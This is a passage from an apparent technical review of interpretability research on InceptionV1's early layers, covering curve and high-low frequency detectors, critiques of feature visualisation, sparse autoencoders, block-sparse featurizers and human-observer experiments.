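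The team therefore studied the full range of activations of one neuron, number 379. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it is positive in only 11 per cent of cases. The family as a whole is active at about 10 per cent of positions. One team member sorted by hand more than 800 images, drawn evenly from different levels of activation, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. He used four labels: a curve in the right orientation, an imperfect one, a curve in an opposing orientation, or no curve.

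The labels matched the activations well. The strongest activations came from good curves, weaker ones from curves that were too flat or at the wrong angle, and the most negative values from curves in opposing orientations. But strong activations are extremely rare. When the team weighted the images by how often each level of activation occurs, the neuron responded weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves. Labelling errors may explain part of this, so the team did not report what fraction of all curves the neuron detects.

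As an alternative, the paper weighted each activation by its size, to estimate roughly how much each range of activations affects later layers. Five activations of 1,000 therefore count as much as a hundred activations of 50. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's total output.

A figure of 55 per cent leaves a lot unexplained. The team addresses this with attribution, which multiplies the activations of the previous layer, mixed3a, by their weights into neuron 379 to show which earlier neurons caused a response. In many of the images labelled "no curve", this revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. He had also begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, so he probably made some mistakes. Still, the evidence comes from one neuron and one labeller, and the argument is partly circular because the team uses the network's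 own line and curve neurons to reject a person's judgement about whether a curve is present.

To test the curve detectors more cleanly than photographs allow, the team drew plain curves of varying orientation and radius. Some of these drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Each neuron responded only within a band of orientations. The band was wider for tighter curves, as expected, because a tighter curve bends through more angles. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. These results rule out the possibility that neuron 379 detects clocks, which appear in many of the photographs that activate it most, or any other object that merely tends to contain curves.

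To test whether the neurons respond to any shape with a suitable orientation, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, more strongly when the whole angle was close to that curve, and more strongly still as the team rounded off the corner. So the neurons prefer curves, although straight edges in a narrow range of orientations excite them somewhat.

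Barely visible changes to the same drawings sometimes shifted a curve detector's response by several standard deviations, and the team found similar fragility in the Gabor neurons of conv2d1. "Detects curves in this orientation" is a good summary of what a curve detector responds to, but it does not predict the response to a particular image very precisely.

Finally, the team rotated photographs that activated one of the detectors. As its response faded, the detector for the next orientation began to respond. Olah and colleagues describe the family as covering the full 360 degrees, but the more detailed measurements show two large gaps and some smaller ones between the ten neurons. This is partly because mixed3b also contains double-curve neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations and help fill the gaps. These neurons make it harder to say that each neuron has one meaning, and they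 make the family a less complete account of the layer. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that directions learned by an SAE fill most of the gaps.

The curve family also shows that neurons do not steadily become less clear with depth. Curve neurons in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly even to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, but the ten in mixed3b do not, so the deepest of these three layers has the cleanest detectors. In mixed4a, just past the conventional end of early vision, the neurons that respond to curves seem to detect particular objects. Unit 406, for example, looked like a curve detector with confusing secondary responses until photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. It may well have a single meaning, but testing it with drawn curves would not have revealed that meaning.

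### Rebuilding the curve detectors from their weights

The tests so far treat a neuron as a black box. The weights allow a different kind of check because they show how the network computes the neuron's response.

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 grid of weights between a simple curve detector and a full one with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the arc. For a simple detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. The grid of weights rotates with the orientation of the full detector, so explaining one detector mostly explains the other nine.

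The computation runs from Gabor filters to crude lines, then to proper lines and simple curves, and finally to full curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this account by setting the weights of a small network by hand, about 50,000 in all, without copying them from InceptionV1. Its curve neurons and InceptionV1's responded in approximately the same way to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

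Few explanations of neural networks are detailed enough to run as a program, and this one works on the stimuli that define the family. It shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce neurons tuned to curves, but it is weaker evidence about how the original neurons process photographs. Drawn curves are an easy case, and the hand-built network did not handle colours and textures as InceptionV1 does. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller incoming weights whose role they do not understand. Each may matter little, but together they may enable the original neurons to work on cluttered images.

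The outgoing weights are also what one would expect if these neurons represent curves. The next layers use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

### High-low frequency detectors

People find what they expect more easily, and anyone might expect an image classifier to have curve detectors. The team's best answer to this worry is a family of neurons that none of its members had predicted. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a, about 6 per cent of the layer, that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other. They typically respond to an object in focus against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. They also respond to changes in detail where no object ends, such as text in a watermark, so they detect more than object boundaries.

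The article repeats the main tests from the curve study. Visualisations optimised to differ from one another still show finer detail on one side than the other. Synthetic images with fine stripes on one side and coarse stripes on the other activate each neuron only within a limited range of orientations, and the ranges of all fifteen neurons together cover the full circle. In the next layer, eight of the twenty neurons with the strongest connections to the family are various kinds of boundary detector. These tend to respond regardless of which side has the finer detail, which makes sense if they serve to detect the boundary.

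How the network builds the family is harder to explain one neuron at a time. The article applies NMF to the weights, rather than to activations, and finds two groups of inputs from conv2d2, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. The fine-texture factor is a weighted sum of conv2d2 neurons, with largest weights of 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55, and it responds to fine detail at almost any angle. So the simplest description of these detectors' inputs combines neurons as early as the network's third layer. This need not be superposition, since the neurons in each group respond to similar things and NMF may only be summarising them. But a dictionary was already useful for a circuit whose output neurons are clear.

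There is fairly strong evidence that the feature is not unique to InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar individual neurons in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. Entezari and Bair (2019) had already used simple shapes from earlier experiments on macaques to find AlexNet units that respond to boundaries between blurred and sharp areas.

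High-low frequency detectors have a counterpart in animals. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded thousands of cells in the first cortical stage of mouse vision and trained a network to predict their responses. For each cell, they used the network to synthesise images that should all excite it strongly while looking as different as possible. Many cells preferred a fine texture in one part of their receptive field, however the texture was shifted, and a fixed, coarser pattern in the other. When the team showed the synthesised images to the same mice, the cells responded at about 75 per cent of the level for their single best image, compared with a predicted 85 per cent. Ding and colleagues say that this arrangement "closely parallels" the detectors found in artificial networks.

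All this makes it unlikely that the family is an artefact of the people who described it. It also counts against the idea that the match between feature and neuron is just luck, because a match that depended on random starting weights should not recur in network after network. The comparison was informal, though, because the team looked for familiar detectors without counting how many neurons in each network had no counterpart elsewhere. Olah and colleagues call their evidence for such recurring features anecdotal.

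### Neurons without a clear description

The team acknowledged that some neurons did not fit. Even in conv2d0, the first layer, the Gabor and colour-contrast filters are messier than in other models. The team guesses that too little of the training signal reached this layer, because InceptionV1 predates techniques that make deep networks easier to train. If so, superposition does not explain all of the mess.

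The larger problem is mixed3b, where many neurons respond to something more complicated than a line or texture but not yet specific to an object. Some seem to be partway to detecting particular animal body parts, yet they respond to many other things too, and the team found them hard to describe. They could be polysemantic, or each could have a single meaning that people have no word for, and visualisations and photographs will not easily show which. How one counts such neurons matters a good deal because mixed3b is the largest of the early layers.

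Even where the team was confident, another method sometimes gave a different label. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels neurons automatically. It uses images in which people have marked the regions that show particular colours, textures, materials, parts and objects. For each neuron it finds the regions of strong response and compares them with the marked regions for every concept:

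$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{area where the response and the concept overlap}}{\text{area that either of them covers}}$$

Network Dissection labels each neuron with the concept that scores highest. In mixed3b, the team found neurons that looked like ordinary detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes, but Network Dissection matched them weakly with something else, often an object that seemed too complex for such an early layer. For neuron 372, the best match was "cat", but the team thought the neuron responded to whiskers pointing left.

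Both labels may be accurate descriptions of different things. Suppose the neuron responds to 100 pixels of whisker, all inside a cat that covers 1,000 pixels. The score for "cat" is then 100/1,000, or 0.1, which is low but will still be the highest if the list has no entry for whiskers. Network Dissection can only assign labels from its list, which suits objects better than the curves and boundaries of early vision. The team's label is more plausible here, because a neuron in mixed3b depends on only part of the image and comes after only a few layers of computation. But Network Dissection applies the same rule to every neuron, whereas a person who chooses labels freely can nearly always find one that seems to fit.

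### Selected examples

Together, the curve and high-low frequency families contain 25 neurons, or 2.4 per cent of the 1,056 in the early layers. In 2015, before the project began, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte warned that such hand-picked units "may be the exception rather than the rule" (quoted in Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, *Don't trust your eyes*, 2023). He added that the meaningful patterns might lie in combinations of units.

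In its defense, the team can point to its overview of early vision, which includes every neuron in the five layers and lets readers inspect each one's strongest connections, partly so they can check for cherry-picking. Olah and colleagues also say that thousands of hours of looking at neurons convinced them that neurons, or in some cases directions that combine several neurons, are typically understandable.

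This answers the charge that the team hid its failures, but the evidence for the other neurons is still weaker than the evidence for the 25. A label based on a few minutes' inspection has not been tested with drawn stimuli, a blind sorting of weak activations, or a reconstruction by hand. The two families were also unusually easy to study. Each repeats one pattern at many orientations, so synthetic images are easy to design and one circuit explains the whole group. A lone texture detector in mixed3b has none of these advantages. Putting a random sample of early neurons through the same tests as neuron 379 would settle the matter.

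### How far to trust feature visualisations

Feature visualisations matter most for the neurons that the team examined briefly, and Geirhos and colleagues challenge them in three ways. They first show that someone with access to a network can alter it to make its visualisations show anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49 per cent accuracy. On photographs, a unit in the last layer behaves as before. On synthetic images, the circuit substitutes the response of a different unit, so a unit that responds to feathers can have a visualisation full of doughnuts. When they did this to the entire last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method, applied to the network ResNet-50, made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without affecting accuracy.

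This result shows that a visualisation need not reflect how a unit responds to photographs. It is not evidence against the Circuits team's labels, because nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 they studied. Geirhos and colleagues also present it only as a proof of possibility.

Next they tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons along the way as a photograph of a cat does. They measured the correlation between the activations in every layer for ten categories. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs from the same category, and 0 means as similar as two from different categories. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third.

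That result concerns visualisations of units in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues chose these because each has a known correct category, which a hidden neuron lacks. A synthetic cat that activates conv2d2 strangely is not evidence that a visualisation of a conv2d2 neuron is misleading. Visualisations of early neurons are probably less misleading, because they involve only a small patch of the image and a few layers of computation, but the experiment does not test this.

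Their third challenge is mathematical. Feature visualisation looks for the input that gives a neuron its highest value, and knowing where a function is highest tells you little about its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this holds even if one also knows the lowest point and both values, and even for very simple functions. Take two neurons that each see two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and consider their totals before the ReLU:

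$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - 3x_2 + 2$$

*f* and *g* both reach a maximum of 3 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and a minimum of −1 when the colours are reversed, so their visualisations are identical. When both pixels are white, however, *f* gives 2, which is closer to its maximum, and *g* gives 0, which is closer to its minimum. The visualisation shows only the sign of each weight.

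This worst-case result proves that a visualisation cannot guarantee a correct prediction, but it does not show how often training produces neurons for which the prediction fails. It also assumes that one has only the visualisation. Anyone who can read the weights of *f* and *g* can tell them apart at once, and in conv2d0 the weights can be viewed as a small colour image. In the next few layers, the weights still explain a neuron well if its inputs are labelled correctly. The case for the curve detectors would lose little without the visualisations, because evidence from drawn curves, weak activations and the rebuilt circuit supports it independently.

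Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real images as well. The Circuits team looked at both, and in experiments people learn more from the real images. But the photographs that activate a neuron most show only the top of its range, so the mathematical objection applies to them too. For the many mixed3b neurons that the team labelled quickly, the evidence comes largely from visualisations and these photographs. The weights help less because each neuron combines many inputs whose own labels are uncertain. If those neurons have weaker second meanings, this evidence would probably not reveal them.

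## Sparse autoencoders trained on the same early layers

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on InceptionV1's early layers tests the Circuits team's labels without relying on anyone's skill at naming neurons. If a layer's neurons are its features, the SAE's latents should mostly match the neurons. Gorton trained SAEs on all five early layers and found latents that looked clearer than the nearest neurons, including one as early as the second layer.

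### Training set-up

Gorton sampled activation vectors at ten positions in each image of ImageNet, the photo dataset used to train InceptionV1. The sample held roughly ten million distinct vectors, and training went through it about 500 times, for a total of 5 billion.

Most positions in a photograph, such as those in a plain background, barely activate InceptionV1. Gorton therefore sampled positions with probability proportional to the size of their activations. This saved computing time and seemed to leave fewer dead latents (ones that never activate). But it also meant the SAEs trained on fewer faint activations, and when a neuron such as 379 fires at all, it usually fires faintly.

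The settings differed from layer to layer:

| Layer | Neurons in the SAE's input | Expansion factor | Latents | λ, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | all 64 | 2 | 128 | 0.1 |
| conv2d1 | all 64 | 4 | 256 | 5 |
| conv2d2 | all 192 | 4 | 768 | 5 |
| mixed3a | 128 of 256 (3×3 branch) | 8 | 1,024 | 3.5 |
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 (5×5 branch) | 8 | 768 | 3.5 |

In each of the two Inception modules, Gorton trained SAEs on a single branch, the channels from one filter size. The SAEs therefore covered 544 of the 1,056 early neurons, and only a fifth of those in mixed3b.

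These settings make it risky to compare depths. The SAE for conv2d0 had the smallest expansion factor and a penalty 50 times weaker than the one for conv2d1. The penalties are not directly comparable because activations differ in scale between layers, but any difference between the two layers' latents could easily come from the settings.

Gorton also noticed that a software library's copy of InceptionV1 handled one normalisation step slightly differently from the original, which changed the model's behaviour significantly. Without the correction, a neuron might not have behaved like the one the Circuits team described under the same number.

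### Neurons that split

For each of five layers, Gorton shows one latent and the neuron most similar to it. Each is shown with photographs drawn at random from ten equal intervals between zero and its highest activation, which can reveal a second meaning that activates it more weakly. All five latents look fairly clear from weak activations to strong ones. The neurons respond to several things or are only loosely related to the latent's subject.

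In conv2d1, latent 196 responds to gradients of brightness. Its largest contributor is neuron 44, which the Circuits team could not place in any family. In the SAE, neuron 44 contributes to several features: brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrasts, and complex Gabor filters.

This may be the most important of Gorton's examples for the question of depth. A neuron in conv2d1 depends on a square of the image only 11 pixels wide, and its weights are unusually easy to read. If neurons are readable anywhere, they should be readable in such a layer. Still, one neuron out of 64 is little evidence about the rest of the layer.

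The SAE also splits neurons that were not obviously confusing. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE represents it with two latents at the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries. "A boundary detector with a preference for fur" was already an accurate description of the neuron, and the SAE made fur boundaries a separate category.

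Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a general element with several more specific ones. It has no obvious end, since an even larger dictionary might separate long fur from short fur. So the network does not necessarily use the finer distinctions that a larger dictionary makes.

### The double-curve neuron

Neuron 359 is one of mixed3b's double-curve neurons, which the Circuits team had already suspected was polysemantic. Gorton's SAE represents it mainly with three latents: one for the left curve, one for the right curve, and one that, like the neuron, responds to both.

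Gorton suspected that the double-curve latent was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, and those of the left and right latents rose.

The penalty has this effect because using one latent for a whole pattern of activity adds less to the penalty than using a separate latent for each neuron. The penalty favoured a single car-front latent in the two-neuron layer described earlier for the same reason. Here, one pattern would be neuron 359 together with neurons that respond only to left curves, and the other would be neuron 359 with neurons that respond only to right curves. The stronger the penalty, the more this difference matters.

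The trend is therefore consistent with neuron 359 taking part in two separate curve features. But an autoencoder can make the same saving whenever two neurons regularly fire together, even if the network uses neuron 359 as a single detector for curves in either orientation. The outgoing weights, which Gorton did not trace, would be better evidence. If neurons in the next layer combine neuron 359 with one set of partners for left curves and another set for right curves, the network treats the two cases separately.

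### How far the examples go

Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and says its examples are probably representative, but does not try to show this systematically. The paper does not report reconstruction errors or count the latents that merely reproduce a neuron. That count would be the most direct evidence on whether the neurons are the features.

The way the examples were chosen matters too. Picking a clear latent and then looking up the nearest neuron favours the latent, because only the latent was chosen for being clear. Starting from a clear neuron might favour the neuron instead. A fair comparison would take random samples of both.

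The examples show that dictionary elements are clearer than neurons in some cases from the second layer on. They give no rate for any layer, so they cannot show whether such cases become more common with depth.

### Features that span several branches

Gorton restricted the SAEs in mixed3a and mixed3b to one branch, assuming that a network would represent each feature in the branch whose filter size best suited that feature. Gorton later added an experiment to the paper showing that this assumption was mostly wrong.

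Gorton trained an SAE on all of mixed3b and measured how much of each dictionary element's weight lay on neurons of the 5×5 branch, ignoring negative weights. Even the most concentrated element had only about 80 per cent of its weight there. Some had almost none, and many seemed to spread over several branches. In preliminary runs on deeper layers, mixed4e gave similar results, while mixed5b, near the end of the network, showed a more even spread, with only a small fraction of elements concentrated on the 5×5 branch.

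Gorton concludes that the branch-specific latents are still valid, but that such SAEs miss some features because of superposition across branches. This affects the curve results least, because curve detectors are among the features most concentrated on the 5×5 branch. It is a bigger problem for interpreting neurons one at a time, because neurons in different branches use filters of different sizes and the Circuits team often treated them as separately specialized.

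"Superposition" may be too strong a word for what Gorton measured, because features can fail to line up with neurons even in a layer that has enough neurons for all of them.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied the same question in the next five modules, mixed4a to mixed4e. These SAEs covered whole layers, had an expansion factor of 16, and used a TopK rule that kept 32 latents active. Each was trained on about a billion activation vectors, taken from the ten positions in each image with the largest activations.

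Bozoukov found that related features tend to favour the same filter size in successive layers. Many features that favour the 5×5 branch respond to animals in a particular pose or part of the picture in mixed4b, and to particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. Colour features favour the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a path from detectors for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, through a general animal feature in mixed4c, to dog fur and dog legs in mixed4d.

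The features are less specialised than the reported percentages suggest. Bozoukov describes the mixed4c feature as specialised because neurons in the 5×5 branch make up about 40 per cent of its "total norm", meaning its length as a vector. But that branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, so its share would be √(64/512), or 35 per cent, if the feature had equal weights on every neuron. For the animal features in mixed4d, the share is mostly between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for an even spread. These features therefore favour the branch, but many of them lie largely outside it.

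Bozoukov's paper also presents examples of features, and does not compare them with neurons in the same layers. It shows that SAEs find recognisable features past the conventional end of early vision, but not that they improve on neurons more there than in conv2d1. The difference in SAE design would confound a comparison of the two papers on this question.

### In what sense the curve features were missing

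Gorton's best-known result is the "missing" curve detectors of the paper's title. Using the same kind of drawn curves as the Circuits team, Gorton found some latents that closely match the known curve neurons of mixed3b and others that respond to orientations in several of the gaps between them.

The detectors were missing in the sense that no single neuron in the family prefers those orientations. But orientation is continuous, and two neurons can jointly represent an angle that neither prefers.

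Suppose neuron A prefers curves at 0 degrees and neuron B prefers curves at 60 degrees. Let both responses fall off in a bell shape with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. For a curve at angle θ and strength *s*, the responses are

$$A = s\,e^{-\theta^2/1800}, \qquad B = s\,e^{-(\theta-60)^2/1800}$$

At strength 1, this gives:

| Angle of the curve | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.14 |
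| 20° | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 30° | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 60° | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Dividing one response by the other cancels the strength, and the angle follows from the ratio:

$$\theta = 30 - 15\,\ln\frac{A}{B}$$

At 20 degrees, for example, the ratio is 1.95, its logarithm is 0.67, and the formula gives 20 degrees. The two neurons together represent every angle in the gap exactly, at any strength. A third neuron that preferred 30 degrees would add no information about a single curve.

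This works only if the responses overlap. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees instead of 30, a curve at 30 degrees would produce a response of about 0.01 in each neuron. The real curve neurons also have a threshold, which would probably reduce such a faint response to zero, so this pair would miss the curve.

However, it cannot be a blind spot for the whole branch. An SAE latent is a function of only the neurons' activations, so if a latent responds selectively to curves in a gap, some combination of the 96 neurons in its input must do so too. The information may come from the flanks of the neighbouring curve neurons, or from double-curve neurons such as 359.

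The two neurons' responses can also be ambiguous when two curves are present. Together, a curve at 0 degrees and another at 60, each at strength 1, produce a response of 1.14 in both neurons, and so does a single curve at 30 degrees with a strength of 1.87. Telling these cases apart requires other neurons, and a direction that includes those neurons might separate them. So a latent in the gap could mark a distinction that is hard to see from the two neighbours alone.

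Gorton, then, found an entry missing from the list of neuron labels. Someone who knows only that A detects curves at 0 degrees and B at 60 would not guess that the layer also represents curves at 30. This counts against coverage if each neuron must be interpreted by itself, but much less if the interpreter may read neighbouring neurons together, as neuroscientists routinely do with cells tuned to different orientations.

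### Pieces of a continuous loop

As a drawn curve rotates through 360 degrees, the layer's activation vector traces a closed loop. A smooth shape like this is called a manifold. *Structuring Sparsity*, from Goodfire, argues that the whole loop is the feature, and that neurons and SAE latents both give a "fractured view" of it.

The two-neuron example shows how an SAE divides the loop into pieces. Suppose it has latents for 0 and 60 degrees. A curve at 30 degrees activates both, and the sparsity penalty applies to their total activation of 1.08. A new latent at 30 degrees can reconstruct the same activity alone with an activation of 0.86, which lowers the penalty by 20 per cent. For a curve at 15 degrees, adding a latent at that angle lowers the penalty by about 5 per cent compared with combining the latents for 0 and 30 degrees. Each further division lowers the penalty by less, but the divisions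 never arrive at a set of "real" curve features. The number of curve latents depends on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found this behaviour in SAEs trained on points from a perfect circle. SAEs with more latents covered the circle with narrower arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of arcs.

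The tiling stopped when the team let the points vary in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be present weakly or strongly. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. A likely reason is that an SAE's encoder selects an arc with a fixed threshold, which can't give a narrow arc at every strength. For example, a latent might switch on when a point's projection onto its direction exceeds 0.9. It would then cover angles up to 26 degrees on either side for points at distance 1 and up to 63 degrees for points at distance 2, but it would never switch on for points at distance 0.5.

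Real curves vary in strength, so this is a serious objection to the idea that SAEs tile them without limit. The objection does not rule out latents that fill gaps, because the loop in mixed3b spans more than two dimensions. If it spans eight, two latents per dimension would make 16, more than the ten curve neurons.

Michaud and colleagues also trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on all of mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of its dictionary elements pointed in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. Either fine tiling or plain duplication would produce this pattern. If two latents have identical elements and divide one feature's activity between them, the sparsity penalty stays the same, so training does little to remove the copy. The team leaves open which happened.

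The most detailed evidence on how SAEs treat manifolds comes from a language model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes. In "capture", a few latents serve as coordinates for the whole manifold. In "shattering", each region of the manifold gets its own latent. In "dilution", many latents cover overlapping regions, and no compact group of them accounts for the manifold.

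The team examined how SAEs of five designs represent colours, days of the week, temperatures and years in Llama 3.1 8B. On average, adding latents continued to improve the reconstruction of a shape well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied, which suggests dilution. Individual latents had smooth, overlapping ranges, much like the two neurons in the example. These results don't show that SAEs on an early convolutional layer behave the same way, although Gorton's curve latents look similar.

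### Describing the loop as one feature

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, looked for whole families of features in mixed3b from the start. The study used 32 versions of each image, made up of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and their mirror images. The method, a variant of the SAE, takes the layer's activity for the original image and is trained to predict the activity for all 32 versions. Each dictionary element has 32 blocks, one for each version. For a curve feature, the blocks for the rotations trace 16 points around the loop.

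The results reproduce some properties that the Circuits team had found by hand. Elements for curves match themselves only after a full 360-degree rotation, while an element for lines matches itself after 180 degrees. In a two-dimensional map, the elements also form clusters that largely correspond to the team's families and are more clearly separated than those of an ordinary SAE.

That comparison favours the new method by construction. Gorton measured the similarity between two of the new method's elements after rotating and reflecting one to match the other as well as possible, but compared the directions of the ordinary SAE's elements without this alignment. A curve at 0 degrees and the same curve at 90 degrees therefore count as near neighbours in the new method's map but not in the ordinary SAE's.

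*Structuring Sparsity* drops the fixed steps. Its block-sparse method replaces each latent with a block of *b* numbers, and each dictionary element with *b* directions that span a small subspace. In the variant used for curves, only the *k* blocks with the greatest length remain active:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g\,\in\,\text{top } k} z_g D_g, \qquad \text{ranked by } \lVert z_g \rVert_2$$

Here *z*_g is the list of numbers in block *g*, and *D*_g holds the block's directions. The length of *z*_g indicates how strongly a feature is present, and the position inside the block can indicate which version of the feature it is, such as the angle of a curve. The method penalizes each active block rather than each number in it, so splitting a loop into arcs does not reduce the penalty.

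The paper first tests this on artificial data, made by adding points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The block-sparse methods recover between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of the individual shapes, while an ordinary SAE recovers about 53 per cent. The data match the assumptions of the block-sparse methods exactly, so this tests whether the methods work when their assumptions hold.

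On InceptionV1, a single block with 16 dimensions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, while each of the ten curve neurons and each of Gorton's latents covered only a limited range of orientations. The block had more than enough dimensions, since ten neurons span at most ten, but nothing in the training indicated that the orientations belonged together.

The paper then splits the block's path into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve makes a full turn. The first three account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. To check that the higher harmonics were not noise, the team fed the block an artificial signal containing only the first harmonic plus noise of matching size. Each higher harmonic then accounted for only 0.04 per cent of the variance.

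*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a less technical account by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes the harmonics as symmetries that the model has learned. A simpler explanation for much of this is that any neuron that responds to a limited range of angles produces higher harmonics, just as a short click contains high frequencies. For a set of neurons with evenly spaced preferred orientations and the bell-shaped responses from the example above, the first three harmonics account for 64, 28 and 7 per cent of the variance in the path of their joint activity. The noise control rules out an artefact of the method, but it does not distinguish learned symmetries from ordinary curve detectors.

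Fel and colleagues also use the second harmonic to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360. But a neuron that responds equally to opposite orientations necessarily has a strong second harmonic, so this explanation mostly restates the observation.

### Whether the network uses the loop or the pieces

The block describes the loop compactly, but that alone doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses the loop as a unit. The evidence comes from responses to drawn curves and doesn't test what later layers use. The Circuits team's evidence about weights gives some support to treating the individual curve neurons as units. Each curve neuron has its own arc of incoming weights and its own ReLU, which applies a threshold only at that neuron's preferred orientation on the loop.

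Neurons and SAE latents both divide orientation into ranges, but the network itself computes with the neurons' ranges. An SAE's ranges depend on the training data, the size of the dictionary and the penalty. The neurons' exact peaks may also be due to chance in training, and another network with the same abilities could presumably have peaks at different orientations.

It is also unclear how many early features are continuous in this way. *Structuring Sparsity* estimates that features in the final layer of the vision transformer DINOv3 have between two and four dimensions on average, and finds that blocks of about that size describe the layer's activations in fewer bits than an ordinary SAE does. The paper gives no equivalent figures for InceptionV1, where curves are only one case, and an unusually well-behaved one. Lines, Gabor filters and high-low frequency detectors also come in many orientations,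 so they are good candidates for continuous features too.

### What the finer features are good for

Arbitrary divisions can still be useful. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares SAE latents to the blind men in the proverb who each touch a different part of an elephant. Each label may be accurate for its own region, but none describes the whole. The post nevertheless concludes that SAEs "remain a useful tool" for researchers who keep this limitation in mind.

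An SAE that reconstructs the activations well preserves their shape, even if it divides that shape among many latents. Bhalla and colleagues showed that one can partly reassemble the pieces by finding latents that consistently fire together or consistently exclude one another, though they warn that this grouping is unreliable when latents have mixed meanings. A latent for curves at 30 degrees is also convenient to study, because one can collect photographs that activate it, or look for its effects in the next layer, without first working out a ratio between two neurons.

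The objection applies to some of Gorton's findings more than others. It is strongest for the latents that fill gaps between curve neurons, because those latents lie on a continuum that the neurons already sample. It is weaker for neuron 359, because its two orientations are far apart and its value alone does not reveal which curve is present. It hardly applies to neuron 44, whose brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters are different kinds of feature, not neighbouring points on one loop. For this neuron, in the network's second layer, the dictionary still gives a clearer description than the neuron does.

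However, tiling reduces coverage, because an SAE has a limited number of latents, and one used to divide a common feature more finely is not available for a rare one. The latent at 30 degrees lowered the penalised total from 1.08 to 0.86. With λ = 0.1, this reduces the loss by 0.022 each time such a curve occurs. A latent for a feature that the SAE was missing reduces the loss by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs at strength 1. If curves near 30 degrees occur at one position in 100, adding the curve latent lowers the average loss more than adding a latent for any missing feature that occurs less than about once in 4,000 positions.

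Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which one common manifold could absorb latents indefinitely, with a small gain from each, while every other feature needed only one latent. In that case, an SAE with 100 million latents found only about 3 million features. They do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, and their experiments with features of varying strength suggest that many do not. But the possibility matters for any claim that an SAE has revealed what an early layer's neurons leave out. A dictionary many times larger than the layer could fill every gap between the curve detectors and still have no latent for a texture that appears in one photograph in a thousand.

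## Experiments with human observers

Gorton's examples show that dictionary elements can be clearer than neurons from the second layer on, but one person chose and judged the examples, and they don't show how common clear units are in any layer. Measuring that requires testing whether people understand a random sample of units. Several teams have run such tests since 2020, most with the same task.

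### The two-image task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task to find out whether feature visualisations help people. The observer sees nine images on the right that activate a neuron strongly and nine on the left that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and the observer picks the one that activates the neuron strongly. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The observer doesn't have to name the pattern, which helps in the early layers, where many patterns have no everyday name.

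Ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 neurons of InceptionV1. They chose correctly in 92 per cent of trials when the examples were photographs and in 82 per cent when they were feature visualisations. In a second experiment, 13 laypeople did about as well as ten experts.

Nine of the 45 neurons were hand-picked because they looked easy to interpret, and the other 36 were chosen at random. Observers did slightly better on the hand-picked ones, but the difference was not significant for either kind of example. This partly answers Kriegeskorte's worry that the neurons shown in publications are exceptions.

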